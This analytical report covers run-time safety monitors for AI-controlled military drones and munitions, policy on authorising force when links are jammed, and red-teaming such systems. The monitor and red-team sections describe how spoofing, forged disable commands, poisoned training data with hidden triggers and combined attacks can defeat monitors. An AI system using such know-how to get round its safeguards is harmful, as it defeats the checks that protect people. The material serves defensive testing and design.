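| Safety monitor | Detect that a limit is about to break | A comparison of the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
| Switch | Choose which commands reach the aircraft | Temporary transfer of control from the pilot |
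| Recovery function | Keep the aircraft safe | Roll the wings level and pull up |

Nagarajan and colleagues worked on the 2021 edition and described it in draft. They explain that the protective parts must meet the assurance level that the learned controller's job would require. The backup may perform worse than the controller, but it must work everywhere the controller does. For each operating condition, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit flight in that condition.

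Jamming can leave a gap in this coverage. In two of the three example designs that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the last resort is a human who takes over. A drone without a link cannot reach that person, so designers need to repeat the coverage analysis assuming that nobody will respond. The third design, a German cargo drone concept, can work without a human takeover. If the drone violates its geofence, the monitor ends the flight to keep it from flying over a populated area.

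### Ground-collision avoidance on US fighters

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The radio link worked throughout, but the pilot could not respond. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call. It levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

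The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

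The rescues are better evidence than the percentages, because in each one a real aircraft was seconds from impact, while the 98% is a developer's estimate. But AFRL does not compare the rescues with the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, so they do not give a success rate. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind the system, which protects against one hazard and, on the F-16, uses one manoeuvre.

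Much of that work went into preventing unnecessary interventions. The designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the engineers decided that the system should wait until it had less than 1.5 seconds left to save the aircraft. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

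Some of these choices would be dangerous on a drone that has lost its operator. Auto GCAS does not intervene when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is sensible with a pilot aboard, who can usually see the ground, but on a drone it would remove the limits from the neural network just when its information was worst. A drone therefore needs a second backup that does not use the failed part, such as a climb on inertial sensors alone. The command to disable the monitor also needs protection, since an opponent who could forge it would not have to defeat the monitor.

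### Flights and simulations with the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software with a pilot aboard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a safety filter on it in September 2024. The filter calculates a number λ between 0 and 1 from the aircraft's distance to its nearest limit, then applies

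(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command.

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ reaches one and the backup, a level turn, takes over completely. The researchers set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence and a maximum load of 4 g, then asked the pilot to try to break these limits.

The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and geofence. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The 14 successes are encouraging, but even if the tests were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from zero to about 23%. Singletary heads a company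 that develops this kind of safety technology.

A human flew the aircraft, so these flights do not show how the filter would handle a neural network. The mathematical guarantee covers both human and neural network control, provided that a tiny change in the aircraft's state never makes the controller's command jump. Software that chooses between a few fixed manoeuvres could break this condition.

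Neural networks have flown the X-62A too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained a new type of network and had it flying the aircraft within six months, whereas training for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme could take years. The paper also notes that the aircraft does not bring in real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The flights are therefore evidence that a network can control a fast jet, but little evidence of how it would behave under electronic attack.

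MiGFlug's commercial blog post *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports that AI had made more than 60 flights by early 2026 and that safety pilots never had to disengage the software. The headline calls the attack real, but the post's list of facts describes the missile as simulated, so its other claims need confirmation. Even if they are correct, automatic limits may have intervened often enough that the pilots didn't need to.

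The closest example of a learned controller under a barrier condition on the X-62A is a simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network controlled a model of the aircraft that was based on flight-test data. The barrier-function filter prevented violations after the researchers had tuned its settings. Suitable settings therefore exist for the simulated cases, but a different aircraft or payload may need new ones.

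Tests on small drones provide some physical evidence. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones as stand-ins for spacecraft. Neural networks controlled the drones while run-time assurance enforced limits on position and speed. Singletary and colleagues also describe how their filter stopped a human-piloted quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence. These results do not transfer directly to uncrewed vessels, because a current keeps moving a boat after its engines stop.

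### How much room a geofence needs

For example, a fixed-wing drone flying straight towards a geofence at 25 metres per second might have a level turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees as its backup. The turn's radius is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and φ is the bank angle. This gives 625 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 110 metres. The drone travels that far towards the fence before flying parallel to it. If it takes two seconds to detect the danger and begin turning, it covers another 50 metres, so the monitor must act at least 160 metres from the fence.

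That margin is enough only if the drone's position estimate is accurate. If the position error grows by one metre per second after the last trusted fix, five minutes without a fix adds 300 metres, and the margin must grow from 160 to 460 metres. The table shows how this affects a square operating area two kilometres on each side.

| Time since the last trusted fix | Margin inside each edge | Share of the area still usable |
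|---|---|---|
| None | 160 m | 71% |
| 1 minute | 220 m | 61% |
| 5 minutes | 460 m | 29% |
| 10 minutes | 760 m | 6% |
| 14 minutes | 1,000 m | None |

After 14 minutes, the drone cannot be guaranteed to stay inside the fence, wherever it is in the area. Before then, it has to find another way to determine its position, leave by a route commanders have approved, or land. A larger area would give it more time.

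A wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the fence adds about 100 metres to the margin, because the drone drifts during the delay and has to turn further before it stops approaching. The model behind the X-62A filter leaves wind out, an omission that matters less for a fast jet than for a drone flying at 25 metres per second. Speed affects the margin even more than wind does, because doubling it quadruples the turning radius.

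### When the monitor has a false position

The wider margin covers only errors that the drone detects, so undetected spoofing can still take it outside the fence without the monitor intervening. Ground-collision avoidance has a similar weakness. AFRL says the F-35 version relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so a false position could lead it to check the wrong terrain.

An opponent can also steer the drone through a monitor that is working correctly. If false signals make the drone appear to be just inside the northern fence, the monitor will turn it south, even if it is in the middle of its area.

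The usual defence against spoofing is to give the monitor data that the attack cannot affect, such as landmarks seen by a camera or height measured by a downward-looking radar. Simple checks that data are arriving and fall within a reasonable range are less useful, because good spoofing passes both. Independent sensors do add weight and cost.

Designers can also widen the margin to cover steady spoofing that is too slow for their sensors to detect. Spoofing at four centimetres per second would require another 144 metres of margin for each hour of flight.

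### When the backup is unsafe

A backup can protect against one hazard and create another. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside and cross a geofence. One monitor may command a climb straight ahead and another a turn. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts. Separate monitors with a fixed order of priority are easier to verify and upgrade, but the drone may cross the fence while avoiding the ground. A single integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

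If the designers use an order of priority, commanders should approve it. Crossing a fence around a training range may be a minor problem, but crossing one along a neutral country's border could be worse than losing the drone.

A fixed-wing drone may be safe while it circles as a backup, but its battery may last only 20 minutes, and the monitor's proof usually assumes that it can keep circling. Designers can treat remaining energy as another limit, so that the backup begins while the drone still has enough energy to reach the next stage of its lost-link plan.

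### When several vehicles react together

Drones that share an operating area are likely to trigger their backups at the same time. If jamming removes satellite navigation from all of them at once, their margins all grow, and every drone near an edge turns away within a short period.

The X-62A filter chose whichever turn was shorter. If two drones using that rule approached a fence side by side at the same height, each angled slightly towards the other, they would turn towards each other. With a turning radius of 110 metres, they would collide if they began less than about 440 metres apart, even though each drone's monitor would have kept it inside the fence.

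Planners can reduce this risk by assigning each drone its own height and turn direction before launch. Designers can also include the distance to other drones in the safety margin, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work for their filter. Each drone must then know where the others are. If the drones normally exchange positions by radio, jamming may cut off this information just as they all begin to turn, so they need either onboard sensors to locate one another or enough initial separation to turn safely without position data.

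### What a monitor cannot check

Run-time assurance can enforce only safety constraints that engineers can define in advance and a monitor can measure. The Department of Defense therefore overstates its value when it claims in its testing guidebook that run-time assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems". The guidebook itself lists defining the boundary of safe behaviour, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge.

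A rule such as "do not cross this line" is a suitable constraint because the monitor needs a position, a speed and a map to check it, and engineers can verify the calculation. "Do not hit a civilian" is harder to check. The monitor would have to recognise civilians, probably with another neural network, which could fail in the same smoke or poor light as the network it was supposed to check.

Designers can substitute limits that are easier to measure. They can restrict attacks to a marked area and a set period, cap the number of launches, or require a minimum distance from hospitals on the map. These limits reduce the harm a faulty controller can do, and a monitor can enforce them without a link. But all of these checks may still pass if a family drives into the marked area after the link fails.

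## Who may authorise force when the operator cannot be reached

A monitor can keep a weapon inside a marked area, but a person has to decide whether an attack there is justified. If the link may fail, that person must decide before launch which attacks the weapon may carry out while out of contact. The United States has published detailed rules relevant to this decision and is now rewriting them.

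### Which US rules apply

The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, with a review every year after that. Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no sign of the updated directive, so how it treats lost communications is unknown. The Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

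Meanwhile, preparations for using autonomous weapons have continued. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Anyone writing a specification therefore has to work from the directive's 2023 text and expect it to change. CSIS describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the Pentagon already had to reissue, cancel or certify the 2012 edition within five years.

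NSPM-11 contains no rule for lost communications and does not rank two of its requirements that conflict when a link fails. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". They must also be robust, meaning they keep performing in varied circumstances, including some outside their intended operating conditions. A jammed munition that continues its attack may be robust, but nobody can monitor or correct it.

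Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. A literal reading counts against any weapon that an opponent can disarm by jamming, though the main concern seems to be suppliers, since the specified remedy is contract clauses. But spoofing that makes a weapon attack the wrong target also degrades it, so the requirement does not settle whether a jammed weapon should continue.

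### How the 2012 and 2023 editions differ

The Department of Defense included a sentence directly addressing lost communications links in the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09. It dropped that sentence in 2023 but widened some related rules.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected | No equivalent sentence |
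| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational limits |
| If the weapon cannot complete the engagement within the limits | Terminate it or "seek" operator input | Terminate it or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons behave this way | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way |
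| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, without selecting people as targets | Those defending against equipment only, but now also over a network from a distance, or in defence of uncrewed vehicles |

The 2012 sentence did not require a weapon to stop when its link failed. A drone could still attack a truck that its operator had selected before the jamming began, but it could not look for another truck. The sentence was part of the conditions for ordinary approval, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet them.

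The 2023 definitions keep much of this. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If engineers design a drone to look for its own targets whenever the link drops, it has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior approval. When the new edition was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as "not a major policy change", which is fair with regard to the approval process.

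The engineering requirement became weaker in the 2023 edition. The definition of "semi-autonomous" depends on what the designers intend, whereas the 2012 sentence required them to prevent a particular behaviour when the link failed. Suppose a drone is tracking a selected truck when it loses its link, and its software mistakenly transfers the track to a bus. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. Under the 2023 edition, its designers have a general duty to minimise such failures but no specific rule about lost links. A buyer can fill the gap by putting the 2012 sentence into the contract.

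The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the termination rule stricter. A jammed weapon can seek input by transmitting a request, but it cannot obtain any until somebody answers. If it can no longer complete the attack within its limits, it must therefore terminate the attack. Losing the link does not trigger the rule by itself. Suppose commanders give a munition 30 minutes to attack a selected vehicle within a marked area, and jamming begins after 10 minutes. The munition may continue while the vehicle remains inside the area, but it must terminate the attack if the vehicle drives out.

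The 2023 edition exempts some supervised, networked defences whose operators may be far away. By definition, operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon in time even during a system failure, and failure includes jamming. Together, these definitions imply that a weapon supervised only by radio does not count as supervised unless its operators can still intervene under jamming. This is a strict reading that the directive does not spell out. A buyer who adopts it would need a protected cable, a second route for the abort order, or a crew beside the weapon.

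### What "minimising failure" permits

The 2012 definition of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already included jamming, spoofing and decoys. The 2023 definition of minimising failure requires unintended engagements to be kept to an acceptable level, not eliminated, so a tester cannot reject a weapon merely because some risk remains when its link is down.

This does not give a jammed weapon permission to fire. The definition sets the aim for the whole design, but each engagement must also follow the termination rule. A munition in a class with an acceptable error rate may still have to abandon an attack because its target has left the permitted area.

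"Acceptable" is difficult to apply because the directive gives no number. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until officials set a threshold for a particular weapon, a programme office and a humanitarian lawyer can disagree about whether the same test result passes. The threshold also needs to apply separately to attacks without a link, because many successes with a working link could otherwise hide a poor record under jamming.

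### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official principles US forces use to choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

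Monitoring depends more on communications than advance approval does. A weapon that needs a human to initiate each attack cannot attack while the link is broken. But if the AI initiates attacks while a human watches, it can continue attacking unmonitored after the link breaks, unless the designers make monitoring a condition of firing. None of the passages Bloomberg quoted addresses this problem.

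The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them. The chapter describes a possible future, so it is evidence of where Pentagon thinking is heading rather than authority to field a particular weapon.

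A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a similar statement that attributes this principle to Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets without further human input. The official may be describing current practice correctly, but the Pentagon could change that practice more easily than a written requirement.

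Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate's proposals for the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but does not explain what that judgement involves. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive as an official there, told NOTUS that legislation protecting the human role in decisions about force could make a difference.

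### British, NATO and Red Cross positions

Britain's Ministry of Defence accepts that a human can exercise control without watching every attack. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but allows a person to provide that involvement by setting a system's operating limits. Its example is a ship that may need to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The example supports advance approval of urgent defensive fire better than advance approval of an hour-long search for targets on land.

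NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive contains a nearly identical principle. Neither document explains how to deactivate a weapon that cannot receive the order. To apply the principle under jamming, designers have to build the shutdown into the weapon, for example by making permission to attack expire unless an operator renews it.

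In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for binding international limits on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

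The British and International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) approaches both rely on limits set in advance, but they differ on whether those limits are enough when nobody can intervene. A weapon that continues attacking without a link to its operator might satisfy the British policy if the limits on the weapon are tight, but it would be hard to reconcile with the ICRC's request for timely human intervention.

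Human Rights Watch (2023) called the US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and organisations want international regulation or a ban. A ban would settle who may authorise force with autonomous weapons, but semi-autonomous weapons would still need a rule for targets that change after an operator has selected them.

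### The case for authority given in advance

Supporters of advance authority argue that disarming every jammed weapon gives the enemy a sanctuary. An opponent could put a jammer beside a missile launcher and protect both. The jammer might cost far less than the weapons it stopped, and opponents would buy more jammers once they knew the rule. The defending side could suffer more deaths from the launcher it couldn't attack.

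On one view, human judgement consists of choosing the target and the conditions of the attack, so it still applies after contact with the operator is lost. Armed forces already accept this for artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing. Commanders can approve an attack on a particular convoy, within a set area and for a set time, and lawyers can examine those conditions more calmly before launch than an operator could in the last seconds of the weapon's dive.

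Some existing weapons can operate without a link. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters. An enemy radar is easier to specify as a target than an enemy soldier because the weapon can recognise the radar's emissions.

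These examples do not show how often such weapons attack the wrong target. The evidence is weakest for the cases with the most autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia's V2U could select and attack targets by itself, but it was describing an enemy's weapon. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

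The comparison with artillery is also limited, because much more can change between approval and strike with a loitering munition. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, close to where the crew aimed it. A loitering munition may circle for an hour and determine when and where to strike within a large area.

### The case that approval goes out of date

In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have separated to seek cover. The formation was a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The directive does not count a model of tank as a specific target group, so "any nearby tank of that model" would not qualify.

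The search would also be unreliable. At 40 km/h, the tanks could have travelled 13 km before the launch alone, which gives a search area of at least 560 square kilometres. Suppose the recognition model finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. If the original formation of ten tanks had 20 other vehicles nearby, about 2% of the vehicles the model identified as tanks would be something else. If the larger area contained the same ten tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, about 53% would be something else. Smoke that lowered detection to 70% and doubled the false-alarm rate would raise that share to 74%.

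Critics see jamming, which often comes with smoke and decoys, as the worst time to rely on a weapon's automated decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that his company's AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV. Anthropic makes general-purpose models rather than missile seekers, so he is warning about AI reliability in general, not reporting how well munitions recognise targets.

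Even with perfect recognition, a weapon could attack the selected truck without detecting that its crew has surrendered, that it now carries prisoners, or that a ceasefire began five minutes ago. An operator with a working link could call off the attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not. Supporters of authorising force in advance can argue that nothing "becomes apparent" to a commander who has lost the link. Critics can answer that a commander who expected jamming should have chosen a weapon or a time limit that allowed for it, because the same article also requires feasible precautions when planning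 an attack.

According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible if the swarm unlawfully attacked a dispersed vehicle. Written conditions would at least let investigators determine whether the weapon exceeded them.

Letting a jammed weapon continue with poor evidence may reward deception, just as disarming it would reward jamming under the sanctuary argument. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign opponents could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. A friendly-fire death or a strike on the wrong site might lead an ally to restrict US access to bases or airspace.

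### Keeping only the permissions whose evidence still holds

A middle position would let a jammed weapon keep a permission only while the evidence supporting it remains good. Separate rules govern how the weapon regains a lost permission. An invented example shows the possible benefit.

Suppose a force launches 100 munitions at vehicles its operators have selected, and jamming cuts the links to 60. Of these, 40 still have an unbroken track of their selected vehicle. The other 20 have lost theirs and found another that looks similar. Assume that one attack in 100 goes wrong when the track is unbroken, and one in four when the munition has lost the vehicle and searched again.

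| Rule when the link fails | Attacks carried out | Expected unintended engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Always stand down | 40 | 0.4 |
| Continue only with an unbroken track | 80 | 0.8 |
| Always continue | 100 | 5.8 |

The middle rule allows 40 of the 60 attacks that jamming would otherwise prevent and adds 0.4 unintended engagements. Allowing the remaining 20 attacks would add five more unintended engagements. Whether to allow them depends heavily on the assumption that one in four would go wrong. If only one in 50 did, they would add 0.4, which a commander facing a serious threat might accept. Both sides of the dispute therefore need the error rate after a broken track, measured under jamming, which cannot be worked out from an overall hit rate.

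An opponent could respond by degrading the evidence the middle rule relies on. If smoke broke another 30 tracks, the rule would allow only 50 attacks, and the opponent would regain much of its sanctuary. But it would still have to hide the vehicle as well as jam the radio, which takes more equipment, and the concealment would have to work against each approaching weapon.

The rule's main weakness is that a sensor cannot check every reason for an attack. An unbroken track is evidence that the truck is the same one, but not that the ceasefire has not begun. For such facts, commanders can only limit how long an approval lasts. If there is a 1% chance each minute of a change that would make them cancel the attack, the total chance reaches about 5% after five minutes, 18% after 20 and 45% after an hour. A commander willing to accept 5% would set the approval to expire after five minutes, or sooner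 in a busy town, where circumstances change faster.

These cases show how the middle position compares with the 2023 directive.

| Situation when contact fails | Position under the 2023 directive | Response under the middle position |
|---|---|---|
| A munition is diving at the truck its operator selected | It may continue within its limits | Continue while the track is unbroken and the approval has not expired |
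| A swarm finds that the selected tank formation has dispersed | It is unclear whether single tanks remain selected | Start no attack, but report positions if possible |
| A munition is searching an area for any enemy radar | It is an autonomous weapon and generally needs senior approval | Attack only the approved kind of radar, within the approved area and time |
| A ship's gun loses the wider network but not its crew | The crew can still supervise it | Let the crew decide, with a warning that the network picture is old |
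| A gun defending a distant base loses its only supervisor | It arguably no longer meets the definition of a supervised weapon | Fire only at incoming weapons covered by advance authority, and hold fire if the radar becomes unreliable |

The distant gun is the hardest case for the middle position. The people it protects may die if it holds fire, but if it fires it may shoot down a returning helicopter, because its own radar may be unable to distinguish one from a drone. Commanders can make this dilemma less severe before the battle by closing the nearby airspace to friendly aircraft, or by placing someone close enough to the gun to stop it by hand. If they can do neither, they have to decide in advance which risk to accept and sign that decision.

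## Setting up and running the red team

Once commanders have approved what a weapon may do without its operator, a red team needs to try to make it do something else. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a red team's purpose as demonstrating what successful attacks would do and which defences work. The team's preparation matters as much as its skill, because a team that has a vague target or assumes a weak opponent can work for months and find nothing useful.

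### Claims precise enough to break

The red team tests claims that a single flight can disprove, such as "after 30 seconds without contact, the drone never leaves its assigned area". It takes these claims from the lost-link table, the recovery rules and the limits that commanders have set. Nobody can disprove a vague claim like "the drone is safe when jammed", because after any accident the designers can argue about whether the drone was really jammed or whether the outcome was really unsafe.

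| System | Claim | An observation that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | After link loss, it lands only where planners have approved | It lands in a field the red team chose |
| Loitering munition | After link loss, it starts no attack once its approval has expired | It begins a dive 31 minutes into a 30-minute approval |
| Defensive interceptor | Without its network or crew, it fires only at incoming weapons | It fires at the simulated track of a returning helicopter |
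| Uncrewed vessel | After link loss, it keeps 200 metres from other vessels | Two vessels head for the same waiting area |
| Decision-support software | It recommends no strike based on an expired report | It dates a delayed report from its arrival and recommends a strike |

A munition that stood down whenever its radio link was briefly interrupted would satisfy its claim in the table, so the team also needs claims about usefulness, such as "jamming the link does not stop an attack on a vehicle that the munition is still tracking".

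### Modelling the opponent

How much access the red team should have depends on what the opponent knows about the system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a programme to build a model red team for AI-enabled vehicles and drones, and lists four levels of access that the programme will compare. As the terms are usually used, a white-box team has the full design, including the recognition model, and a gray-box team has part of it. A black-box team can only feed the system inputs and watch the outputs. A hidden-box team has no such access and has to work from what it sees in the field.

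| Illustrative opponent | Knowledge | Equipment | Patience | Access for the red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local militia | Has watched some flights | One jammer, smoke | Hours | Hidden-box |
| Regular army | Has captured a damaged example | Jammers, spoofers, decoys | Weeks | Gray-box |
| Intelligence service | Has stolen design files or infiltrated a supplier | All of these, plus tampered data | Years | White-box |

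White-box testing usually finds the most faults per day, so it makes sense to start there and then see which faults a team with less access can still exploit. Designers of loitering munitions have a weak argument if they object that no real opponent has their source code, because armies use these weapons in large numbers over enemy territory, where some will come down intact.

Testers can easily underestimate a patient opponent because tests are short. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1 in 50 chance of working, an opponent who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The opponent may also tamper with training data long before the battle, or falsify a system's position so gradually that no alarm sounds.

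### Who is on the team

SABER combines specialists in physical deception, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA encourages bidders to add experts in computer vision and robotics, but a bidder with only one of these skills can still compete because DARPA assembles the final team. A team testing fail-safe behaviour would also benefit from an operator who has flown the system through real outages and someone who knows the conditions lawyers attached to its use.

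In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), separates the attackers from the "blue teams" that supply the systems. A third group, from government, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. According to DARPA's answers, the attackers will learn from the results of each exercise but will not iterate with the blue team.

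Separating the red team from the programme it tests matters because a programme manager whose budget depends on a good result has reasons to prefer gentle attacks. A red team is more independent if it chooses its own attacks, has its own funding and reports its findings to someone above the programme manager. It still needs the designers' documents and some of their time. The designers should be able to correct factual errors in a finding, but not delete it.

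### Safety and spectrum rules

Jamming and spoofing signals can travel beyond the test site, and a transmitter strong enough to affect a drone in flight could reach airliners. Teams can do much of the work in a shielded chamber or by feeding false signals into the receiver through a cable. Outdoor transmissions need permission from the spectrum authority and warnings to aviation. Someone outside the red team should be able to switch off every transmitter at once.

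Switching off a drone's radio by software is a safe and cheap way to imitate jamming, but it reproduces only a complete loss of signal. Under real jamming, half a message may be corrupted or the link may return for two seconds, and these conditions tend to expose faulty recovery rules.

Safety rules can also hide the failure the team is looking for. If the safety officer ends a flight at the boundary of the drone's assigned area, nobody learns whether the drone would have crossed it. Where there is room, the range boundary should lie well outside that area. Warheads should be inert, and the range needs an independent emergency link for ending the flight. The drone's software must not be able to use that link in place of the one the team is jamming.

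### Attack, record, repair and attack again

SABER plans a nine-month exercise for each of its two systems, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the first mainly measures performance before the red team has improved its methods. The gaps between experiments give the red team time to learn from the results. In a programme that aimed to fix the system, designers would use the same gaps for repairs.

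The team should record the attack, the sensor readings, the permission state and the vehicle's true movements against a single clock. The true movements have to be measured from outside the vehicle, for example by range radar, because a successfully spoofed drone will log that it stayed where it should. The team should also record failed attacks, since a software update may make them work.

Repeating the original attack after a repair shows only that the designers blocked that attack. If they stopped a six-second pause in jamming from restoring a permission, the red team should also try pauses of four and ten seconds.

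### What to attack

| Target | Classes of attack | Effects to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Links and navigation | Jamming, delay, replay, false position or time | Missed abort orders, wrong return location, no alarm |
| Sensors and perception | Concealment, decoys, blinding, deceptive patterns | Missed targets, false targets, a track that changes vehicle |
| Training data and models | Poisoned examples, tampered updates, hidden triggers | Errors that appear only in certain conditions |
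| Lost-link and recovery logic | Pulsed interference, link loss at the worst moment | Permission that returns too early or switches repeatedly |
| Operators and command staff | False reports, too many alerts, time pressure | Approval of a bad recommendation, or dismissal of a good one |

Bastian marks eight points of attack in a diagram of a battlefield AI system, from the surroundings its sensors observe to the software that runs the finished model. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testing has been "overly focused on the model". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports the same criticism of civilian practice.

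Learned navigation is one case where a red team needs to test the whole system, because testing only the spoofing detector can miss a successful attack. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports experiments in which false satellite signals could mislead a drone's learned navigator even when the attackers kept to values that the autopilot's spoofing detector would accept.

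Data poisoning is hard to test on a short schedule because the damage appears only after developers retrain the model. DARPA says SABER will test poisoned data pipelines but does not guarantee that blue teams will train on the red team's data. A red team with little time can plant harmless, marked examples and count how many reach the training set. This tests the data checks without damaging a model.

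On recovery logic, Oktenli points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Oktenli also suggests testing whether a system keeps old evidence after its software version changes. For example, a munition might receive a new recognition model in flight but keep a target identification that the old model made.

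### When one attack prepares the next

Combined attacks matter because a drone's backup system depends on something that can also be attacked. Suppose a drone navigates by satellite and switches to a camera when satellite signals fail. In a hypothetical test, jamming the satellite signals makes it miss its landing site in only 2% of flights, because the camera usually guides it there. Altering the landmarks the camera uses also makes it miss in only 2% of flights, because satellite navigation still works. Doing both might make it miss in most flights, rather than the roughly 4% expected if the failures were independent, because the jamming forces the drone to rely on the camera that the altered landmarks deceive.

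The order of attacks can matter too. If the landmarks change while satellite navigation is still good, the software may detect the mismatch and stop relying on the camera. The five classes of target in the table above give 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered triples, too many for a team to try in a week on the range.

The lost-link table helps the red team choose its attacks. At each transition, the team attacks whatever the system will rely on next. Against the surveillance drone, the team would cut the link, falsify the drone's position data, obscure the landmarks, and then test whether it can influence which field looks safe for landing.

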